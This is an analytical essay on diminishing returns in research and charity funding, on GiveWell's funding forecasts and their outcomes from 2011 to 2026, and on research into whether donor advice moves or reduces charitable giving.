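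In some data, output peaks and then falls as funding rises. Jeremy Berg, a former director at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), found that laboratories published more papers as their NIH funding rose to about $750,000 a year, and fewer beyond that. *Research groups* (2015) describes this result and notes that it led the NIH to give extra scrutiny to applications from well-funded laboratories. A constant-elasticity curve can't reproduce such a peak, because on that curve more money always adds something. Marginal Revolution's *Is NIH funding seeing diminishing returns?* (2018) quotes a study of whole institutions that received between $3 million and $440 million a year from 2006 to 2015. The better-funded institutions were less productive, in both publications and citation impact.

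These studies compare researchers who differ in many ways besides their funding. Better scientists tend to win more money, which makes large grants look more productive than they are. Large laboratories may also do more expensive work, such as clinical trials, which would make them look less productive. Doubling a particular laboratory's grant might therefore have a quite different effect from the one these studies suggest.

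The best grant size also seems to vary by field. In *How large of a grant size is appropriate?*, Duan (2022) examined 739 Chinese research grants awarded in 2011. Duan compared each project with those that produced the most publications and citations with similar funding and staff, and checked whether more of either would help. The results favoured larger grants in geography, larger teams in management research, and neither in physics. But the largest physics grant was only about 1.7 times the smallest, so the data can't show the effect of a fivefold increase. Duan also excluded projects that had published nothing and stopped counting publications in the month the projects ended, which undercounts the output of slower projects.

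China's science foundation raised its average grant from 350,000 to 590,000 yuan between 2010 and 2011. Comparing projects before and after that increase might have been a better test than comparing projects within 2011.

Other studies conflict on whether funding helps at all. *Political Hegemony, Imitation Isomorphism, and Project Familiarity* (2024) contrasts two of them. One, of 397 American anaesthesiology researchers, linked grants to more publications and citations. The other, of over 3,000 academics in Chile, found no effect on the quality of research. Mongeon and colleagues attribute such conflicts mainly to differences in methods and in the people studied. Duan also cites arguments that money should be concentrated because a large grant can bring together scientists from different fields for riskier, longer-term work.

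Even if every scientist's returns diminish, a field's total output can grow faster than its funding. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) assumes diminishing returns for each researcher, yet in one simulation an 85% rise in total funding increases total output by 160%. The paper attributes this to a composition effect, meaning the result depends on whose budgets grow most.

For example, suppose one scientist has $1 million and another has $100,000, and each produces ten papers. Giving the second another $900,000 raises total funding by 82%. If η is 0.5, the second scientist's output rises to about 32 papers, so total output more than doubles. When new money goes to laboratories that already have plenty, output can grow by a smaller percentage than funding.

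If a large laboratory does little with its last $100,000, the money may do more good at a smaller laboratory in the same field. Donors then have a reason to spread grants more widely within the field, but they have a reason to leave it only when good smaller laboratories are hard to find.

*The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2007) comes closer to measuring cause and effect. It covers successful and unsuccessful applications to the NIH from 1980 to 2000, for postdoctoral fellowships and standard research grants. One of its methods compares applicants who scored just above the funding cutoff with those just below it. The two groups should be similar in ability, so a difference in their later work is probably due to the grant. Winning led to about one extra publication over the next five years. The effect may be this small partly because many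 of those who narrowly missed out found money elsewhere, in which case the study measures the value of an NIH grant over the next best source of funds.

Even this study compares getting a grant with not getting one, and only for people near the cutoff. To measure η, a funder would need to randomly select some of a group of similar grantees to get twice as much money, then follow everyone's results for several years. None of these studies did that with scientists, and the curves for GiveWell and for animal charities are based on even weaker evidence.

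## GiveWell's funding forecasts and what followed, 2011 to 2026

A donor doesn't need a returns curve if an evaluator tells her, in time to act, that a charity has enough money. GiveWell has made such judgements since 2010 and put figures on many of them, so we can check them against later events. To get them right, GiveWell has to predict both how much money good work will need and how much other people will give.

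### Charities that seemed to have enough

In October 2011, GiveWell said that VillageReach had no short-term need for more money. By March 2012, GiveWell thought the charity could use about $1.5 million that year. The estimate changed mostly because time had passed and VillageReach had revised when it expected to spend its money. VillageReach also couldn't get other funders to pay the health workers who ran its programme in Mozambique, so vaccine deliveries in two provinces stopped for several months in 2011. It decided to pay for this work itself when necessary. The project's expected cost roughly doubled, and VillageReach cut its plans from eight provinces to four.

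Within five months of saying that VillageReach had no room for more funding, GiveWell believed that the charity did have room, and that its work would probably be much less cost-effective than expected. GiveWell's re-analysis in March 2012 also somewhat weakened its earlier conclusion that the original pilot had raised vaccination rates. A donor who left VillageReach in 2011 may have been lucky. The reason she was given soon stopped being true, but she avoided a struggling project.

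GiveWell made a longer forecast for the Nurse-Family Partnership. In 2007 the charity had secured about $50 million to support it until fees from local programmes could cover its costs. In *Nurse-Family Partnership and room for more funding* (2010), GiveWell estimated that existing commitments would last through 2015 and that the charity would save any further gifts until then. GiveWell didn't go back to test this forecast. In a note later added to its review of the charity, GiveWell (2010) said that reopening the investigation wasn't a priority.

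A reader, David Joerg, pointed out that if all of a charity's donors stopped giving because it had "no room", it couldn't pay for its current work. GiveWell replied that its estimates assumed other supporters would keep giving. It intended its advice for people who gave mainly because of GiveWell's analysis, and thought people with their own reasons for supporting the charity might do well to continue.

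GiveWell directed its new donors to the Against Malaria Foundation, which had trouble spending their money. By November 2013, GiveWell had tracked $10.6 million in gifts resulting from its recommendation, but in that time the charity had funded only one net distribution, which cost about $1 million. GiveWell suspended its recommendation until the charity committed most of the money it held.

According to GiveWell's *Change in Against Malaria Foundation recommendation status (room-for-more-funding-related)*, the charity's sudden growth was part of the problem. When GiveWell first ranked it top, its largest distribution had been 270,000 nets, carried out with a non-profit partner. It now had enough money for about 4 million nets, so it had to negotiate with governments. Governments could often choose larger funders instead, and some were reluctant to collect and publish as much data as the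 charity wanted. GiveWell couldn't tell which obstacle mattered most, but it still believed there was a worldwide shortage of nets.

The Against Malaria Foundation disagreed that it lacked room for more funding. It replied, "It is straightforward to find people who want and need nets", but said it wouldn't hand them out where theft was likely. In *Why we continue to recommend the Against Malaria Foundation* (2013), Giving What We Can kept the charity on its own list, though it thought its disagreement with GiveWell was smaller than it seemed.

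GiveWell expected that another few million dollars would worsen the charity's position, because it would have to arrange more distributions. But with $30–40 million, it might have been able to pay for a whole country's nets, which would have made it a more attractive partner. The charity may therefore have been able to use a very large gift but not a moderate one.

The suspension lasted a year. In 2014 the charity committed about $8.4 million and was considering possible distributions worth $36 million. GiveWell's *Our updated top charities* recommended it again, with a target of $10 million over four months. Meeting that target would give the charity about twice as much to commit as it had committed in 2014. According to its *Metrics Report 2025*, GiveWell was directing $55 million a year to the charity by 2025.

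GiveWell was right that nets were needed but overestimated how quickly one charity could provide them. Its 2011 advice moved donors away from a charity that could soon use another $1.5 million and towards one that took about three years to commit most of what they gave. GiveWell was also slow to react, and lists infrequent updates on its top-ranked charity in 2013 among its past mistakes (GiveWell, 2024).

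### The forecast of November 2021

Ten years later, GiveWell made a forecast for all of its work. GiveWell published these figures to accompany its announcement that it would hold money back:

| Year | Money available | Funding needs identified | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $560 million | $450 million | $110 million left over |
| 2022 | $870 million | $740 million | $130 million left over |
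| 2023 | $950 million | $1,000 million | $50 million short |
| 2024 | $890 million | $1,250 million | $360 million short |
| 2025 | $960 million | $1,500 million | $540 million short |

GiveWell forecast a surplus that would last only two years. It planned to roll over $110 million into 2022, but expected that by 2025 it would be able to fund less than two-thirds of the needs it found. It kept raising money because it thought that pausing for a year or two would make it harder to raise money later.

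The available money seems to include what GiveWell expected to carry over from the year before. Without that carryover, the forecast implies new income of $760 million in 2022, $820 million in 2023, $890 million in 2024 and $960 million in 2025. GiveWell said it wasn't very confident in the figures, because both its income and the needs it found had grown surprisingly quickly.

The surplus came from one donor, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which had raised its support from $100 million in 2020 to $300 million in 2021. Coefficient Giving (2021) acknowledged that GiveWell would hold some money over as a result. Without the extra $200 million, GiveWell would have been $90 million short of funding the same needs that year.

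GiveWell expected its wider search for programmes to keep finding room for more funding. For instance, it said it might one day direct hundreds of millions of dollars to treating malnutrition. In 2025 it directed about $38 million to it. GiveWell had raised the larger sum only as a possibility, but the example shows how hard it is to predict where there will be room for more funding.

### The surplus disappears

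GiveWell reversed its message less than eight months later. GiveWell (2022) announced in July that it expected to raise $500–600 million that year but could recommend up to about $750 million in grants at 6x or better. It planned to raise its bar from about 6x to 10x, and it paused investigations of programmes clearly below the new bar.

Berger and Favaloro published Open Philanthropy's account on the same day. Open Philanthropy had expected GiveWell to find about $430 million in funding opportunities at 8x or better in 2022, but GiveWell was on course to find at least $600 million. Open Philanthropy's available assets had fallen by about 40% since the end of 2021. It gave $350 million instead of the $500 million it had tentatively planned.

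GiveWell originally forecast $740 million in funding needs, close to the $750 million it reported in July. But the forecast probably included programmes as weak as 5x, as the figure for 2021 did, while the July figure counted only those at 6x or better. GiveWell had been roughly right about how much it would find to fund, but too pessimistic about how cost-effective those programmes would be.

By November, GiveWell had identified $900 million of highly cost-effective funding gaps and aimed to raise $600 million (Kaplan, 2022). The forecast surplus of $130 million had become a shortage of $300 million. Of the $430 million difference, about $160 million came from larger needs and $270 million from having less money, though the split is rough because GiveWell's cost-effectiveness bar had changed between the two estimates. Open Philanthropy's smaller grant accounts for $150 million of the $270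 million. Much of the rest was rollover from 2021 that the forecast had counted on but that didn't exist.

GiveWell miscalculated how much it would have left at the end of 2021 and rolled over "substantially less" than $110 million, so its critics had objected to a larger delay than the one that took place. If GiveWell had held $110 million, grants above its new bar could have filled over a third of the gap that Kaplan described.

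The reversal also exposed a problem with moving the bar to match each year's income. In early 2022 GiveWell might have encouraged a charity to prepare a proposal for a 7x programme, but by July it would have turned that proposal down. In a reply to a reader, GiveWell's Miranda Kaplan said that big swings in financial markets were an argument for a higher, firmer bar, with money rolled over to even out differences between years. The experience of 2022 therefore made GiveWell more inclined to hold money back.

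The mistaken forecast also affected what GiveWell's staff worked on. In a March 2022 strategy paper for its board, GiveWell still made finding more room for funding its primary goal, with a target of $1 billion by the end of 2023. Raising money was the second priority, but four months later lack of money was the main problem.

### Donors who held off

Berger felt partly responsible for the funding gap in 2022, because he thought the earlier message had led some donors to hold off on giving. He and his wife planned to help fill the gap with half the balance of a fund they had saved for an exceptional opportunity.

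GiveWell was less worried in *Assorted updates*, a review written for its board about a year after the announcement. Most donors it spoke to had understood the decision to roll money over. Some had given less or waited, and others later told GiveWell that they were giving more in 2022 because it was now short of money. GiveWell's fundraising was very strong in 2021, even excluding Open Philanthropy's money and a $50 million gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. GiveWell couldn't say how much more it might have raised without the announcement. By late 2022, nobody seemed to be still discussing the rollover in public.

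These accounts are compatible, since a few large donors could have held off without visibly changing the total. There is a little more evidence for GiveWell's view. Subtracting Open Philanthropy's planned $500 million from the implied new income for 2022 leaves about $260 million that GiveWell expected from other donors. It raised roughly $250 million from them, despite the fall in stock markets. But nobody knows what they would have given if GiveWell had said nothing.

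Waiting to give wasn't necessarily a mistake, either. Berger guessed that GiveWell's marginal recommendation in 2022 would do about 20% more good than the one in 2021. GiveWell expected to hold extra money until 2022 anyway, so a donor who waited and gave GiveWell the same amount that year would have lost little or nothing. The harm came from people who gave to something worse or never gave the money.

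GiveWell concluded that it had drawn unnecessary attention to the rollover, even given what it knew at the time. It was probably right about the tone, but if it had said nothing, donors who wanted their money spent quickly couldn't have chosen to give elsewhere. A short notice with a range of possible outcomes would have served them better than a precise figure, especially one that GiveWell had miscalculated.

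### Cuts from the largest funder

In April 2023, GiveWell admitted that its 2021 post had given a single estimate and hardly discussed uncertainty. It now estimated a 50% chance of raising between $400 million and $800 million in 2025. It also set a goal of raising $500 million from donors other than Open Philanthropy by that year.

In 2021, Open Philanthropy tentatively planned to give $500 million for 2023. By April 2023 it had cut the plan to $250 million, and that October it promised $300 million to cover three years, or $100 million a year. GiveWell (2023) no longer expected to raise $1 billion in 2025, and warned that it would probably have to leave unfunded some programmes that could save a life for roughly $7,500.

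Open Philanthropy's assets had fallen, it had shifted money towards other causes, and it thought the bar it was setting for its uncommitted health and wellbeing money might be slightly higher than GiveWell's. None of this meant that poor countries needed less help or that GiveWell's programmes had become worse, and Open Philanthropy had as much confidence in GiveWell's research as before. How much GiveWell could fund therefore depended partly on how good opportunities looked in unrelated causes, such as reducing the risks from advanced AI.

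Open Philanthropy had also counted on the $421 million that GiveWell expected from other donors in 2024. Those donors gave $307 million, 27% less. Coefficient Giving cited the shortfall as one reason for committing $175 million for 2026. That commitment partly corrected the mistake, but only after two years.

In November 2024, GiveWell said it had also begun to spread its funds over a longer period so that it wouldn't have to turn down good grants for lack of money. It now plans to start each year with enough money for that year's grants.

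This makes its 2025 figures easy to misread. GiveWell raised a record $616 million in its 2025 metrics year, which ran from February 2025 to January 2026, but directed only $427 million. It had started the year with $413 million, which covered nearly all the grants it approved. After operating costs of $23 million, it raised about $166 million more than it used, which was about 50% more than the rollover it had planned in 2021. The $427 million therefore doesn't measure how much good work GiveWell could find, or show whether the $1.5 billion of needs it had forecast for 2025 existed.

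The funding needs of individual charities also changed sharply. GiveWell directed $302 million to its top charities in 2024 but $125 million in 2025. It attributed the drop to the charities' particular funding needs that year and said its view of their programmes hadn't meaningfully changed. Meanwhile, donors nearly doubled their gifts to the fund reserved for those charities, from $64 million to $126 million.

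### When governments withdraw

Early in 2025, the United States stopped or cancelled much of its foreign aid. It had been spending $12–15 billion a year on global health, and in February the State Department announced aid cuts of about 90%. GiveWell feared for a time that all American malaria funding would stop that year.

By mid-April, GiveWell had made only about $18 million in emergency grants. In a podcast, GiveWell (2025) explained that many of the expected gaps had closed. As far as it knew, about 85% of American malaria programming had come back, at least for the time being. GiveWell had been trying to fast-track a grant of over $10 million for malaria medicines when it suddenly heard that the shipments were moving. Some charities had enough cash to wait a few months. GiveWell tried to make some grants recoverable in case the original funding returned.

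Other gaps were real, but GiveWell didn't know enough to fill them quickly. The United States had cancelled most of its family planning programmes, an area fairly new to GiveWell. It had also cancelled contracts that provided packages of care, such as malaria treatment, help for malnourished children and care for mothers. GiveWell's director of research, Teryn Mattox, said GiveWell was used to funding extra services where basic ones already existed, and hadn't formed a view of how cost-effective these packages were. Mattox worried that some were closing before GiveWell could judge them.

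GiveWell and Open Philanthropy had commissioned predictions from forecasters with strong records, who on average expected American global health aid to fall by about 50% in 2026. That would remove $6–7.5 billion a year, roughly ten times what GiveWell raised in 2025. By the end of its metrics year, GiveWell had approved 25 grants worth $53 million for urgent needs caused by the cuts, less than 0.5% of what the United States had been spending on such aid each year. GiveWell made about $50 million more in these grants in the first half of 2026.

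Even if GiveWell had known its own income exactly, it would have had difficulty judging saturation in early 2025. A donor reading the news in February would have expected almost unlimited room for emergency grants, but by April much of that room had disappeared in the programmes GiveWell knew best. In the other programmes, GiveWell still had to work out which gaps were worth filling.

### More wrong about income than about needs

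Several of these forecasts can be compared directly with what happened.

| Forecast | Amount expected | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs at 8x or better in 2022 | $430 million | At least $600 million | At least 40% higher |
| All needs in 2022 | $740 million | $900 million | 22% higher |
| Open Philanthropy's giving in 2022 | $500 million | $350 million | 30% lower |
| Open Philanthropy's giving in 2023 | $500 million | $100 million | 80% lower |
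| Other donors' giving in 2024 | $421 million | $307 million | 27% lower |
| Open Philanthropy's giving in 2025 | $500 million | $100 million | 80% lower |
| Other donors' giving in 2025 | About $450 million | $516 million | 15% higher |

The forecast for 2024 comes from April 2023, and the others are from late 2021. For 2025, GiveWell aimed for $1 billion, assuming $500 million from Open Philanthropy and roughly $450 million from other donors. It fell about $330 million short of those two sums combined. Open Philanthropy accounted for the whole shortfall, since the other donors gave $66 million more than expected.

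GiveWell misjudged needs in both directions. It underestimated how many good programmes it would find in 2022, overestimated how fast the Against Malaria Foundation could buy nets, and at first feared that the aid cuts would leave larger gaps than it later found. These errors are harder to measure, because GiveWell finds only the needs its researchers look for, and they look harder when it expects more money.

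GiveWell's April 2023 range was much more accurate than its single estimate from 2021. GiveWell's actual income of $616 million fell almost exactly in the middle. But GiveWell had given the range only a 50% chance of being right, and the top was twice the bottom, so donors could learn little from it about whether GiveWell would be short of money.

That may not matter much if returns fall slowly. Suppose GiveWell's last grant would be at 10x if it raised $400 million. If it raised $800 million instead, the last grant would be at about 7.7x on the gently falling curve from 2021, but only 1.25x on the much steeper curve implied by what GiveWell can add within months. A donor who gives every year can rely more on the gentle curve, because GiveWell can keep money until it finds a good use for it. The accuracy of this year's forecast matters more to a donor who insists on immediate spending.

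### Expecting a flood in 2026

The two funders' bars have moved a great deal over these years:

| Date | GiveWell's bar | Coefficient Giving's bar, in its own units |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 10x | 1,100–1,200x |
| October 2023 | 10x | About 2,100x |
| December 2025 | 8x | About 2,000x |
| July 2026 | 6x | About 1,000x |

GiveWell lowered its bar to 6x early in 2026, before its largest funder's new commitment. By mid-year, it had committed over $400 million, nearly as much as in all of 2025, helped by a much larger research team. In September, GiveWell (2026) still expected its grants for the year to approach or exceed $1 billion. If they reach $1 billion, GiveWell will have met the goal it dropped in 2023 one year late.

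Coefficient Giving changed its mind even faster. In December 2025, it committed $175 million for 2026, but thought practical limits would probably stop GiveWell from spending the full amount that year. Seven months later it raised the commitment to $1 billion, because it now expected far more money from new and existing donors and wanted charities to start hiring and expanding before that money arrived.

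It called the $1 billion a "one-off surge." But by the end of November, it had promised another $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028, an average of $1.75 billion a year, which is more than the surge.

Like the plans of 2021, these plans rely on assets whose value could fall. Coefficient Giving acknowledged that much of the future money depended on "the valuations of some extremely volatile assets", and that it was quite possible the money wouldn't appear. But GiveWell is in a better position than in 2021, because its largest funder has committed the money for 2026, whereas in 2021 GiveWell was relying on a tentative plan for the following year. If the new donors don't appear, charities could be left with staff and programmes that nobody can afford to keep funding.

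Hopes rose again on 19 November 2026, when the AI company Anthropic first sold shares to the public. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund and matches employees' gifts of shares. One widely read estimate suggests that the valuations of the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving.

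Much less may reach GiveWell, and the money may take time to arrive. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier donors, but told AsiaOne that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Nobody knows which causes the new donors will choose.

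To see how much these doubts matter, suppose the founders give away 5% of their $112 billion each year and a tenth of that goes to GiveWell's recommendations. GiveWell would get $560 million a year, nearly as much as it raised from all its donors in 2025. If the founders' stock loses half its value, they give away 2.5% a year instead of 5%, and GiveWell gets a twentieth of that instead of a tenth, the amount falls to $70 million a year.

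Coefficient Giving accepts that GiveWell's next dollar will do less good than in the past couple of years, and that some donors can rationally give elsewhere as a result. But it thinks donors shouldn't overreact. It sees a strong case for giving now instead of waiting a year, because GiveWell and its charities need to grow before more money arrives. It also doesn't think the decline is a reason to switch from GiveWell to other work in Coefficient Giving's global health and wellbeing areas, because it aims for the last dollar to do equal good in both.

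Coefficient Giving stands to benefit if donors follow this advice, since it is betting that others will take over from it. The advice is mostly sound anyway, because a fall in GiveWell's bar from 8x to 6x changes the best choice only for donors who know of a giving opportunity between 6x and 8x.

The argument for giving now is less convincing for someone giving a few thousand dollars. The charities' plans for growth depend far more on the billions that Coefficient Giving has promised than on one small gift, and GiveWell may not spend a gift made this December until 2027. A donor who isn't sure, but who really will give the money later, could reasonably wait until after the spring, when it will be clearer how much Anthropic's employees are giving. However, the last time GiveWell said it had more money than it could use, the surplus was gone within eight months.

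## Whether money and people move where the advice sends them

Even when an evaluator is right that a charity has enough money, telling donors to give elsewhere does good only if enough of their money goes somewhere better. Suppose the next dollar does 2x at the well-funded charity and 8x at another. The advice does good if more than a quarter of the money that leaves the first charity reaches the second. If the next dollar at the first charity still does 6x, more than three-quarters has to reach the second. The closer the two charities are in the good they do per dollar, the larger the share that has to arrive.

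A donor told that a cause is well funded will probably still donate the money if they have pledged a share of their income, but otherwise may spend it on themselves. Economists have studied the closely related question of whether an appeal for one charity brings in new money or takes it from other charities.

### New money or moved money

If people set aside a fixed amount for charity, whatever an appeal raises comes at the expense of other charities, and donors who turn away from a fully funded charity will give to others instead. But if appeals bring in money that people would otherwise have kept, a donor who hears that a charity has enough may keep her money.

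Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2017), in *Lift and Shift*, used the records of 107,559 British donors who held accounts for charitable giving. These donors made 4.5 million donations to more than 80,000 charities between June 2009 and July 2014. During that time, the Disasters Emergency Committee, which raises money jointly for 13 large aid charities, launched six national appeals. The table compares donations after an appeal with their normal level.

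| Time since the appeal | Committee and its 13 charities | All other charities |
|---|---|---|
| First five weeks | 381% higher | 10% higher |
| Weeks 6–10 | 54% higher | Lower |
| Weeks 11–15 | 12% higher | About normal |
| Weeks 16–20 | About normal | About normal |
| All 20 weeks | 71% higher | No overall change |

Total giving was almost 7% higher over the 20 weeks. If the disaster appeals had only moved money around, other charities would have lost about 4.5% of their donations, and the data ruled out a loss that large. Donors gave to other charities sooner than they otherwise would have, but they didn't give less. Health charities were an exception, with donations about 5% lower over the whole period. The change in timing appeared only among people who gave to the appeals, so marketing by the other charities probably didn't cause it. Televised fundraising nights also raised total giving,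 and donations to other charities didn't fall afterward.

These donors were unusually generous, with just over half in the top tenth of British donors. They also couldn't take back money they had put into their accounts, so some of the "new" money may have been money already there that they would otherwise have given to charity in a later year.

*Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?* (Deryugina and Marx, 2020) avoided this problem by using American tax records, which cover gifts to every registered charity. Deryugina and Marx studied the 327 tornadoes that killed at least one person between 2002 and 2017. Because nobody can predict where a tornado will strike, they could compare giving in the same places in years with and without a deadly tornado elsewhere in the state. For each additional death, people in the same state but more than 20 miles from the tornado's path gave about $2.2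 million more to charity. Deaths are used here as a measure of a tornado's overall severity, since each additional death is associated with about eight more injuries and $18.5 million more damage.

The estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to over $4 million. Charities near the donors didn't lose money, but Deryugina and Marx couldn't check charities in other states. Their data also include only households that itemise their tax deductions, which are about 30% of households but make about 84% of individual donations.

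Tornadoes in other states had little clear effect on giving, and distance seemed to matter less than whether the tornado hit the donor's own state. So a Missouri family that gives because of a tornado in Missouri may not give the same amount to malaria nets if it hears that the relief effort has enough money.

Other evidence suggests that people's budgets for giving are more fixed. In many laboratory experiments, people who have the chance to give to one charity give less to others. *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, by Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues, found that information on the importance of charity raised donations to charities and reduced donations to politics. A review cited by Deryugina and Marx calls the evidence "decidedly mixed".

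If appeals mostly create new giving, an adviser who praises a good charity increases total giving rather than only redirecting it. The same adviser may reduce total giving by announcing that a charity is full. However, these studies all measure what happens when a need appears, and the effect may not reverse when a need goes away. A donor who has already decided to give may behave quite differently from one who hasn't yet heard an appeal.

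### When a charity stops asking

Donations can also fall because a charity with plenty of money stops asking for more. In *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, Andreoni and Payne (2011) studied how government grants to a charity affect its private donations. They used the tax returns of 8,062 American charities from 1985 to 2002, mostly in social services, housing and food. A natural disaster can raise both grants and donations, so they used methods that try to isolate the effect of the grant.

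They estimated that a $1,000 grant reduced private donations by $727. The charity spent $137 less on fundraising, which cost it $772 in gifts, while the grant itself attracted an extra $45. After counting the savings on fundraising, the charity was only $410 better off:

$1,000 − $727 + $137 = $410

In this estimate, donors gave less because the charity made less effort to reach them, not because they knew about the grant. When Andreoni and Payne left out some types of charity, donors' own reactions explained up to 30% of the fall in donations, but reduced fundraising still explained most of it.

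Andreoni (2019), in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, explains that many charities set a target for the year and more or less stop fundraising when they reach it, even if another dollar spent on fundraising would bring in more than a dollar. In effect, these charities judge for themselves when they have enough money. But they don't tell their donors where else to give, and donors who aren't asked may not give at all.

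In an experiment outside an American grocery store, Andreoni and two colleagues placed Salvation Army bell ringers at one or both of the main doors. When a bell ringer at one door asked people to give, traffic through the other door rose by 30%. When bell ringers stood at both doors, asking aloud nearly doubled donations compared with only ringing the bell. Some shoppers evidently gave only because they couldn't easily avoid being asked. If a fully funded charity stops asking at the door and no other charity replaces it, shoppers will probably keep much of that money.

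Grants don't always drive other money away. In a study of more than 13,000 Canadian charities, private giving fell by nearly the full amount of a government grant, but the losses came from fundraising events such as gala dinners. People who gave directly gave more, and Andreoni thinks they may have taken the grant as a sign of quality. In Britain, researchers compared charities that won large National Lottery grants with others that applied and failed. The grants raised charities' total income, so they didn't fully displace other sources. The evidence that they attracted more money was strongest for charities with incomes under £1 million.

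These studies track the charity that receives the grant but not where its former donors give next. Donors might give the $727 that an American charity loses to another charity, or spend it on themselves. When a large funder like Coefficient Giving pays for most of a charity's budget and the charity cuts its fundraising, the loss is small if the donors move to something equally good and large if they stop giving. A funder could limit the loss by requiring the charity to keep up its fundraising, as Andreoni and Payne suggest for governments, but that makes little sense if the charity has no good use for more money.

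### What donors do with the news

A researcher could test the advice directly by telling a randomly chosen half of a charity's donors that the charity has enough money for now and that another charity could do more good. The researcher would then record everything both groups gave over the next year or two. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

Some experiments come fairly close to testing this. When people chose between charities with low and high annual revenue, they tended to favour the smaller one. When people learned how much several charities had raised in total, gifts shifted towards the one that had raised the least, and fewer people gave nothing. This suggests that donors can respond to information about funding without losing interest in giving. But the experimenters asked participants to make a single decision and listed the alternatives, whereas a donor who reads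 at home that a charity is fully funded has to find an alternative and decide to give to it.

News that a charity has received a lot of money can also attract more. Drouvelis and Marx (2022) list more than a dozen studies in which people gave more when they learned that others had given generously. The donors may have taken the gifts as evidence of quality, or wanted to match what others gave. An evaluator who writes that a charity has raised $10 million might therefore increase donations to the charity. Writing that the next $10,000 would do little good there might reduce them, but the experiments test something much closer to the first message.

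According to a review by de Wit and Bekkers, *Government support and charitable donations* (2017), an extra dollar of public money reduces private gifts by an average of 64 cents in experiments where people can see what the government gives. In studies of real donations, it increases private gifts by an average of 6 cents. A likely reason for the difference is that most real donors don't know how much public money a charity gets.

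*Heterogeneity in Crowding-Out* (De Wit, Bekkers and Broese van Groenou, 2017) matched six rounds of a Dutch national survey, from 2002 to 2014, with charities' accounts and newspaper articles about their subsidies. The articles often gave a misleading picture of how subsidies were changing. Donations were lower when newspapers covered public funding more, but only among highly educated people.

Public money displaced some donations to health, social services and nature charities, but not to international development. De Wit and colleagues had suggested that such differences arise because people can see what happens when a homeless shelter gets more money, while the need for aid in poor countries is practically endless. GiveWell gives much of its advice about fully funded charities to people who donate to aid in poor countries, and they may find it especially hard to believe that a charity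 has enough money.

GiveWell's readers are far better informed than most of these Dutch donors, and many choose charities because of its research. They are more likely to follow its advice, but they are a small part of the giving public. Some donors held off in 2021 after GiveWell announced a surplus, but we can't tell whether the announcement was the cause, because there was no similar group of donors who didn't hear it.

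Even donors who understand and believe the advice may have other aims. Null points out that someone who dislikes risk may spread her gifts over several charities, accepting less expected good in return for more certainty. Better information about the charities' results would give her less reason to do this. It would have less effect on a donor who gives for the pleasure of supporting a particular charity, because learning that the charity has enough money doesn't make another one as enjoyable to support.

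Advice to wait may be easier to follow if the donor first commits to giving. In a laboratory experiment that Andreoni describes, asking people to promise a gift within the next week raised donations by 50% compared with asking them to give today. But a week is much shorter than the year or more a funder might want to wait, and the participants had made a promise, unlike a donor who merely decides to "give later".

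### Letting someone else move the money

A donor can avoid these problems by letting someone else redirect her gift. Brucato, Abouzied and Blauvelt (2017), in *Redistributing Funds across Charitable Crowdfunding Campaigns*, calculated how many campaigns on LaunchGood, a crowdfunding site for the Muslim community, could have reached their targets if the site had moved money between campaigns running at the same time. They used past donations from 7,935 people to 228 campaigns, whose targets averaged about $19,500.

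| How the site moves money | Campaigns that reach their target | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 85 | 37% |
| Only out of campaigns that would fail | 175 | 77% |
| Out of any campaign, including those with a surplus | 180 | 79% |
| Only between campaigns the same donor chose | 109 | 48% |
| The same, while keeping each donor's order of preference | 99 | 43% |

Surplus money was a minor part of the problem. Moving money out of failing campaigns rescued 90 more campaigns, and adding the surpluses from successful ones rescued only another five. Most of the waste came from donors spreading their money over campaigns that each got too little to be useful. This is the threshold problem again, and a rule that only takes money away from fully funded charities wouldn't solve it.

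Respecting donors' choices made the scheme much less effective, mainly because only 17% of donors had given more than once. The site has no second choice to use for donors who have backed only one campaign. Effective altruist funds avoid this problem by asking donors to accept the fund managers' judgement in advance.

The calculation assumes that everyone would have given the same amounts under the new rules. Brucato and colleagues themselves warn that donors may give less if their money could go to a campaign they dislike, and that organisers may try less hard if they expect a rescue. The calculation also counts a campaign as a success when it reaches its target, whatever good it does, so a site could raise its success rate by rescuing many small, pointless campaigns.

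### Charities with the same goal

Charities also influence where money goes, and one that is already well funded may keep competing for it. *Competition with a Common Purpose* (Jaag, 2026) models two charities with similar goals. Each values its own results and also gives some weight, ρ, to the other's. The weight is 0 if a charity cares only about its own results and 1 if it values both charities' results equally.

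The model divides the effect of fundraising into "lift", L, which raises total giving to the cause, and "shift", S, which moves money between the charities. A small amount of extra fundraising by one charity changes its own income by L + S and its rival's by L − S.

For example, a charity could advertise itself and raise $100,000, of which $80,000 would otherwise have gone to its rival. Then L is $10,000 and S is $90,000. Or it could promote the cause and bring in $30,000 for each charity, so L is $30,000 and S is zero. If both charities do equal good per dollar, the table shows what each campaign is worth to the charity that runs it.

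| Weight on the other charity's results (ρ) | Advertising itself | Promoting the cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| 0.5 | $60,000 | $45,000 |
| 1 | $20,000 | $60,000 |

The cause gains $20,000 from the first campaign and $60,000 from the second. The charity will make the better choice only if it gives the other charity's results at least 64% as much weight as its own. A general limit on fundraising wouldn't fix this, because it would discourage both campaigns. Jaag suggests that a foundation could instead subsidise joint appeals, which bring in more new money.

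Moving donations from one charity to another can do more good even if total giving stays the same. If the next dollar does 2 units of good at a well-funded charity and 8 at its rival, giving it to the rival does 6 more units of good. An evaluator's advice to leave the well-funded charity can produce this gain. The charity itself would stop competing for donors only if it gave its rival's results more than a quarter of the weight it gives its own, because each dollar it wins does 2 units of good and takes 8 from the rival. Even then, it might keep competing, because Jaag allows for charities that also value their own survival and reputation.

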